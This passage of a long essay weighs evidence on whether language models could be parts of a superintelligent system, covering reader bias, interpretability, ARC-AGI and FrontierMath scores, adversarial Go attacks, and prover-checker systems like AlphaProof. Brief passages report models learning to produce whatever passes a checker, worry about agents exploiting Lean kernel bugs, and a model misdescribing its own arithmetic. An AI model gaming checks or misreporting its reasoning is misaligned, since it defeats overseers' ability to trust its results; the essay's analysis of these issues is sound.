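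Telling readers who wrote a text can also bias their judgment of it. In a Villanova University study, more than 1,600 people each rated one of six short stories, three of them by ChatGPT, with author labels that were sometimes false. Readers rated the AI stories higher, but they also gave higher ratings to any story labeled as human-written, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found a similar effect across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. The Michigan Ross business school puts the average penalty at 6.2%.

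*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels. Its readers rated stories labelled as human-written 4.72 on average and those labelled as AI-written 4.52, a difference of about 4% in the usual direction. With only about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size, so it hardly contradicts the larger study. Unlabelled text thus benefits from readers' old habit of inferring a mind behind the words, while an AI label slightly lowers its ratings regardless of its quality.

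### Language and thought in the brain

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A writer can produce a grammatical sentence like "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small" while being confused about which object was small.

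Their evidence comes from the human brain, where language and thought depend on largely different areas. Brain scans show a network, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly when people read, listen or speak, but weakly or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or work out what someone else is thinking. Strokes sometimes destroy most of this network and leave a person with global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Some of these patients can still do sums, play chess and reason about cause and effect.

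The aphasic patients show that thought can survive the loss of language. A sceptic about ChatGPT needs evidence of the reverse, good language with poor thought. The best evidence was the models themselves, which by 2023 wrote almost faultless English but failed at simple reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was a later case closer to the aphasic patients, because it was good at competition mathematics but its writing was hard to read.

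An artificial network may not divide its work as the brain does. A single model learns grammar and facts from the same text by the same procedure, though Mahowald and colleagues accept that separate functions might form inside it during training. But they warn against inferring that a model thinks well from its fluent language, and against dismissing its language ability because it reasons poorly. They expected reasoning to require extra training or extra parts, and later reasoning models did get extra training. The comparison with the brain also fits the claim that language models could be parts of a superintelligent system fairly well, since the human language network is one specialised part of a larger system.

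### Parrots and the argument from prediction

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, the models stitch together sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument a year earlier with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other person is confronted by an angry bear, has only sticks for defense, and asks for help. The octopus doesn't know what would work because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

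Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued the opposite in interviews in March 2023. In his view, predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. His example was a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. To predict the next word well, a system would have to weigh the clues, motives and alibis.

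Training rewards a network for learning any regularity that reduces its prediction errors. Grammar and stock phrases are easy to learn, and once the network has learned them, the remaining errors depend on what the text is about. The network can't eliminate all of these errors by memorizing. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add one ten-digit number to another, far more than the number of parameters in any network, so a network that predicted every answer correctly would have to contain a procedure for addition. Likewise, if the octopus heard enough talk about bears, sticks and levers, a model of how those things behave would improve its predictions, even if it never left the sea.

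Sutskever also argued that such training need not stop at the human level, because a good enough predictor could work out what a person of great insight would say, even if no such person had ever lived. If he is right about that, prediction supports the whole-system claim as well as the component claim.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "well enough". The argument describes what a perfect or near-perfect predictor would contain, but actual training stops well short of that. A network may reach a low error rate with rules of thumb that fail in unusual cases, as happened with long additions in 2025. Researchers therefore need to check each model separately to see whether it has learned how the world works or only such rules, and they can try to do this by examining its internals.

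### Looking for the world inside the network

In an early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This shows that the network was using this information about the board to predict moves, and that it wasn't just an incidental pattern.

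Anthropic applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". When writing rhyming verse, the model activated a candidate rhyme word before it began the line, then wrote the line to end on that word. Both results are evidence that the model does more than string likely words together.

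Another of Anthropic's examples shows that a model's fluent account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. Anthropic also said that its technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so these examples show what a model can do internally but not how often it does so.

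Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the best evidence on the other side. In 2024 they trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained another transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of systems.

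Those were small models with narrow training, and a model that has read physics textbooks can state Newton's law. A defender of Sutskever can say that the orbits were too easy a test, because a model could predict them accurately without the law, but the defender then concedes that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct internal representation. The parrot theory fares worse because it is false as a general account of language models, some of which demonstrably build and use internal representations of what their text is about. It can still be right about how a model produced a particular good paragraph.

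### Separating the fluency from the content

If an impressive piece of model writing were translated into clumsy English, whatever remained impressive would not depend on the prose. Russell's 26-word Cinderella would lose its charm but keep its alphabetical order, which anyone can check letter by letter. A correct proof would still be correct. Most of the passages that won readers over in the literary contest would no longer be impressive, and neither would GPT-4.5's slang.

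Fluency alone shows that a system has command of the language. This is modest evidence for the component claim, because any superintelligent system that deals with people would need a part that can do this, and before 2020 nobody knew how to build one. Fluency is almost no evidence of general ability, because models that fail at reasoning write about as well as those that succeed. In 1990, writing like GPT-4o's would have been strong evidence of intelligence, since no known method could produce such text without it. Now that such a method exists, a reader who wants to know how capable a model is has to test it on tasks that take more than good writing.

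## Tests designed so that memory is not enough

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on a remembered answer is to change the question. Researchers have also built puzzles that each follow a new rule, and a benchmark of hard mathematics problems whose text stays private. These tests defeated most language models at the time, but the best models of late 2026 score close to 100% on several. Memory of the answers can't explain these scores, so people now argue about how much of the success comes from practice on similar problems.

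### Changed numbers and useless facts

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Every version of a question needs the same steps, so a model that can work out the steps should do about equally well on all of them.

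Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original questions to 79.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Contamination would produce this pattern, since the original questions are public. But *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained part or all of the drop in several cases. By the paper's analysis, only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

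Mirzadeh and colleagues lowered scores far more by adding a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added fact is that five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. In another question, a shopper buys school supplies at current prices, and the added fact is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

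| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With a useless fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. But the kiwi answers don't look like recall of a stored solution, because both models doubled 44 and added everything up correctly before the one bad step. That step looks more like a habit of using every number, which the models may have learned from thousands of school problems where nearly every number is needed. The habit was already weaker in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, whose score fell about 15 points when useless facts were added, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. Developers have spent two more years on reasoning training since then, so the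 2024 drops are a poor guide to current models.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Practice on school problems still helps with reworded ones. François Chollet wanted a test in which earlier practice would be nearly worthless. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by its skill at any particular task. Suppose a chess program has played 100 million games and narrowly beats a person who has played 2,000. The program is more skilled, but the person learned much more from each game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Russell's definition also depends on learning quickly, so a good test for the paper's definition is also a fair test for his.

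Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure. A puzzle with the second rule might go like this:

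1. The first grid contains a blue shape of four squares, a red one of six and a green one of nine. Afterwards only the green shape is left. The rule could be "keep the green shape" or "keep the largest".
2. The second grid contains a blue shape of twelve squares and a green one of five. Afterwards only the blue shape is left, so colour can't be the rule.
3. The test grid contains a red shape of seven squares and two smaller ones. The solver has to draw the grid with only the red shape in it.

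People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the last one doesn't help much.

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants copied this approach for three years. Making language models larger hardly helped, and models that answer without written reasoning still do badly at these puzzles. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the puzzle's own examples before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made large gains by writing out their steps. Several models now score 98.5%.

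ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve them. IntuitionLabs gives scores of 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

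According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems of 2025 proposed a solution, then repeatedly checked and revised it until it stopped improving. This method suits the puzzles well because a proposed rule can be checked against the puzzle's own examples, and a wrong rule will usually fail to reproduce at least one of them.

Much smaller systems can also do surprisingly well. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters only on ARC puzzles. Training and answering together took about four hours on one graphics chip. The model solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They say this is over 5,000 times cheaper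 than the best competition entries of 2025, which implies those cost nearly 20 cents per puzzle.

Cognizant's model can't write a sentence or add two numbers. If a system that narrow can score 76%, that score is weak evidence of general ability, at least when the developer may have prepared the system for the puzzles.

There are signs that developers' models have been trained on ARC-style puzzles. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does, so its training data must have included ARC material. That could be an accident, since much of the material is public. A developer could also train for the test deliberately, by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation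 believes that accidental or deliberate training of this kind inflated scores on the first two versions.

### Games without instructions

For the third version, in March 2026, the foundation hired game developers. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, 110 of them private and deliberately different from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has a handful of actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one action turns a container and another pours paint, and then use both to copy a picture.

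The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. It tried each game on ten members of the public and accepted it if at least two finished every level. Some untrained people can therefore finish each game, but a typical person wouldn't finish them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

The human used for comparison is slightly better than average among those who completed the level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as the human, would score 1/15, or about 6.7%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which allows for little more than a few opening levels.

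ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 attempts by the next two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had worked out what both actions did by the sixth step, but it never put the two facts together. In a different game, memory did harm: GPT-5.5 had seen so many descriptions of old games that it mistook the new one for the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong rules.

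Progress after that was extremely fast. These are official scores from ARC Prize, all from 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
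| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort but only $26,098 at maximum effort, where it needed fewer moves.

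Part of the rise came from the software around the models. GPT-5.6 went from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted settings like these as fair if every customer can use them, but not software made for the test. The difference is still large for current models. Under the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would play worse too, so the higher figures seem the fairer comparison with people. But they belong to a model with a memory system attached, so they are better evidence that a language model could be part of a superintelligent system than that a bigger one would be enough alone.

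### Unpublished mathematics

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Models may search the web, because looking up papers is normal in mathematics and the problems aren't online. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

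The early and late scores aren't directly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's roughly 50 problems and removed another 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Models that answered faulty problems correctly may have scored lower than they should have. But faulty problems can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that the company had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it held, they should do better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them, compared with 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen. The difference isn't statistically significant with so few problems, but it is the opposite of what cheating would be expected to produce. An earlier model,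 GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were ones OpenAI didn't have, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

According to systems-analysis.ru, the corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 right out of 41, so it missed at most one of the problems that Epoch AI had kept back. Neither a leak nor memory plausibly explains that result.

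Epoch AI has moved on to problems with no known answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each model $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. This score isn't comparable to the earlier 97.6%, because no mathematician had solved any of these problems either.

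### How a superhuman Go program loses

A fixed set of problems, even a private one, tests a system only on the questions that someone happened to write. An opponent who looks for the system's weaknesses can get a very different result. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

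The attacker wins by steering the game into unusual positions where KataGo makes serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Without further training, the attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs. Human experts learned to use the same strategy and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. The researchers found that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

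KataGo isn't a language model, so this doesn't show that language models have the same fault. But Go was the standard example of a game that AI had mastered, and the fault went unnoticed through years of wins against strong players because ordinary opponents never played the positions that expose it. Models with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath could also have unnoticed faults, because nobody chose those games or problems to exploit the particular model taking the test. That would be a good reason for a superintelligent system that contains a language model to include other parts that can catch its blunders.

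### Jagged ability

People often call AI ability "jagged" because a model can do something very hard and then fail at something that looks easy. GPT-5.6 was an extreme case. OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that by July 2026 the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The same model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that untrained people can finish. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad by human standards but scandalously good by those of other models, since GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% three months earlier.

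The two settings that OpenAI changed account for some of the gap, but 38.3% is still a strange score for a model that can settle a famous conjecture. *ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for the rest. It argues that reasoning models do well where the underlying model already knows a lot about the subject and where training can check answers exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but an unfamiliar game meets neither at first. The paper considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise label because models are strongest in the areas where their training was focused. This seems a good explanation of why ability is jagged, but not much of a reason to drop the word.

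Some of the jaggedness also comes from ranking tasks by how hard people find them. People find the games easy because a lifetime's experience has taught them how objects move, block each other and fall, and they find research mathematics hard because almost nobody has practised it. Tasks needn't be hard in the same order for a system with a different history, and even a pocket calculator would look jagged on this scale.

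The unevenness also differs between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, one scored 72.4% and the other 2.6%. Differences in setup might explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference. A prediction of ARC-AGI-3 scores based on the first two versions would have been badly wrong for one of the models.

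### Telling ability from practice

When a model's score jumps, its developer may have made it more capable, trained it on that kind of problem, or both. Any of these would raise the score, but they differ in what else they should improve.

Claude Opus 5's results show how hard it can be to tell reasoning from prior learning. It was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and ARC Prize credited its 30.2% score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it was relying on something it had learned earlier. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way,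 it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this fits training on that genre of game. Witness is only one person's benchmark, though, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC Prize competitions, which ended in December 2026, give some idea of how far training for the games could take a system with no claim to general ability, because entrants build their systems for the test and run them offline. Faisal reports that the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI to reach 91.25%, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. So when a company doesn't publish its training data, a score of about 70% on the games is only modest evidence that its model learns new skills well. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence, since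 no purpose-built entry came close, but it doesn't rule out heavy practice.

The case for real ability is stronger in mathematics. OpenAI certainly trained its models on huge amounts of it, but students also train heavily, and the models' training carried over to problems nobody at the company had seen and a few that nobody anywhere had solved. That is broad ability within one subject. But Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much practice a skill took, and by that measure a model that needed millions of training problems did worse than a student who needed a few thousand.

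The cleanest test of that kind uses models that developers finished before the test existed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 under those conditions. No later model can repeat this, because the format has been public since then. The next opportunity should come with ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027 and which will require new ideas instead of new combinations of old ones. A high score in its first week would be much better evidence of general ability than the same score six months later.

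## Language models joined to checkers, from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

The most direct way to test whether a language model could be part of a superintelligent system is to see what happens when a part is missing from systems that already combine several. In the best-studied examples, a neural network proposes something and a separate program checks it. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model and a proof checker settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, though it is less clear what each of the three contributed.

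### AlphaGo with a part missing

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. AlphaGo, the example Russell gave the senators, tries only promising ones, because its neural networks let it ignore most of the legal moves and end each trial well before the end of the game. After each trial, it updates its estimates for the moves it tried, and it finally plays the move it has tried most often.

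Search without strong networks was much weaker. Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, most of which used the same kind of search. The networks also need the search. AlphaGo Zero, a version from 2017, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves alone. The Elo system converts a rating gap d into the weaker player's expected score:

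expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A gap of 2,130 rating points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. The network would still have been nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

AlphaGo's networks were not language models, and Go has fixed rules and a definite winner. AlphaGo shows that the design works, but not whether a language model could replace those networks.

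### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does put a language model there. Its equivalent of the Go board is Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking.

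Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean displays this as a goal. The person enters a command, called a tactic, that rewrites a as 2m and b as 2n. The goal is now to find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. Entering k = m leaves an equation that doesn't hold in general, but entering k = m + n completes the proof.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The system learns in a cycle:

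1. A version of Google's Gemini translates about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations are inaccurate, but an inaccurate statement is still something to prove or disprove.
2. A transformer with three billion parameters, which has already learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, looks at the current goal. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
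3. Lean applies each tactic, rejects the illegal ones and returns the new goal.
4. A tree search like AlphaGo's uses the estimates to decide which goals to work on next.
5. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the transformer more likely to propose the tactics that led to it. The system can then solve harder problems.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, after people had translated them into Lean. One was the hardest problem that year, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students have four and a half hours for three problems, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, generating variants of the problem and practising on them throughout.

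The researchers tested AlphaProof on a set of past Olympiad problems. Raising the search time from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips increased the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Practice on variants added roughly another 15 points but took much more computing. To run, AlphaProof needs both Lean, which supplies the goals and the reward, and the language model, the only part of the system that generates steps to try.

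### AlphaEvolve

Many useful problems call for a better solution rather than a proof. DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for these problems, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in 2025. The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores the first on a measure such as speed. AlphaEvolve picks a few of the best programs found so far and gives them to Gemini with their scores. Gemini suggests a change to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and AlphaEvolve stores it for later rounds if it does well. Gemini's parameters stay the same throughout, so everything the system learns about the problem is in the stored programs and their scores.

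AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard fast method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Google also adopted a scheduling rule it found, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

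Novikov and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and repeated two of the mathematical tasks. Results were worse when they stopped feeding earlier programs back to the model, when they left background information out of its instructions, and when they used only a small language model. The small-model result is the most relevant to whether language models could be parts of a superintelligent system. Programmers had for decades evolved code through random changes, nearly all of which break the program. A language model suggests changes that usually make sense, and the worse results with a weaker model show that the quality of the suggestions matters even when a machine discards the bad ones.

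### How much a checker adds

Suppose a language model solves a certain problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. (All the numbers here are invented.) The chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

If a model solves a problem in one of every 1,000 independent attempts on average, the chance of at least one correct answer in 5,000 attempts is about 99%. A perfect checker would find that answer, so even this model can be part of a system that is almost always right. Without the checker, the user has 5,000 answers, about five of them correct, and no way to tell which.

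A slightly imperfect checker spoils this very quickly. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the chance that the checker passes a wrong one, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right, if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

In the last row, five right answers and about 50 wrong ones get through. Adding a second checker that also passes 1% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 9% back to 91%, but only if the two checkers make unrelated mistakes.

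Checking each step helps even more than checking the final answer. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step of a 20-step proof right, it will write the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. If a checker could approve each step before the model went on, the model would need two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. Lean gives AlphaProof only part of this benefit, because a tactic can be legal and still lead to a dead end.

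Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks an idea will probably lack it every time. If a model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts at half the problems in a set and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 0.1%, but 5,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about half the set. A checker can also accept a proof of the wrong statement, because it tests the formal statement it was given, which may not be what the person who wrote it meant.

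Training can also make the formula inaccurate, because the formula treats wrong answers that pass as accidents, and a model that developers reward for passing will learn to produce whatever passes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models helped people find a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and that some users worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

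### Kambhampati's division of labour

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks language models should never do the checking themselves. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues proposed a system in which a model suggests a plan, outside programs test it and report any errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes. The model can also help people write the rules the checkers use.

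His group's standard test is a puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 produced a valid plan about a third of the time. When a plan-checking program sent GPT-4 the errors in its plans, for up to 15 rounds, the figure rose to 82%. The group then renamed the blocks and actions with unrelated words, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 reached only about 10% on this version even with the checker, so the checker couldn't make up for suggestions that were nearly all bad.

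In a related study, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4 criticise its own answers. Its performance collapsed, partly because it rejected correct answers. With a reliable outside checker, its performance improved greatly, and most of the improvement remained when the checker gave no explanation and the model just tried again. Most of the gain in those tests therefore came from making more attempts and filtering them well, as in the calculation above, and little came from the model learning from its mistakes.

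This was sound advice about GPT-4, but as a statement of what language models can't do, it was out of date within months. In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones without a checker. Kambhampati's design is still a version of the component claim, since it has the model come up with ideas. He disputes that a model can also be trusted to judge them.

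### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It had the same time limit as the students and no internet, code or proof checker. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score in the same way. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed Lean, people to translate the problems into Lean, and several days to get a silver.

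Until then, many people had expected hard mathematics to require a hybrid system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had argued shortly before that newer models succeeded because they relied on exact tools such as code interpreters. OpenAI's result is evidence against a strong form of that view, at least for problems that take a person an hour or two. OpenAI said the model was a general reasoning system that it had not trained specifically for the Olympiad. Marcus called the result impressive but asked how the model differed from earlier ones and what each problem had cost, and OpenAI didn't answer.

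Working without a checker in the exam also doesn't mean that the model learned without one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade as many proofs as such training would need. OpenAI evidently found a way round this problem but has not disclosed it, so a checker of some kind may have contributed a lot to the model's training.

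### A strip without zeros

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all those other points have real part 1/2 and so lie on one line.

The positions of the zeros determine how regularly primes occur. A smooth formula gives the approximate number of primes below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the formula's error is at most roughly x^θ, ignoring a smaller factor. For numbers up to 10^16, θ = 1/2 allows an error of about 100 million, while θ = 7/8 allows one of about 100 trillion. Before October 2026, nobody had proved such a bound on the real parts for any fixed θ below 1. The region known to contain no zeros became thinner further up the plane.

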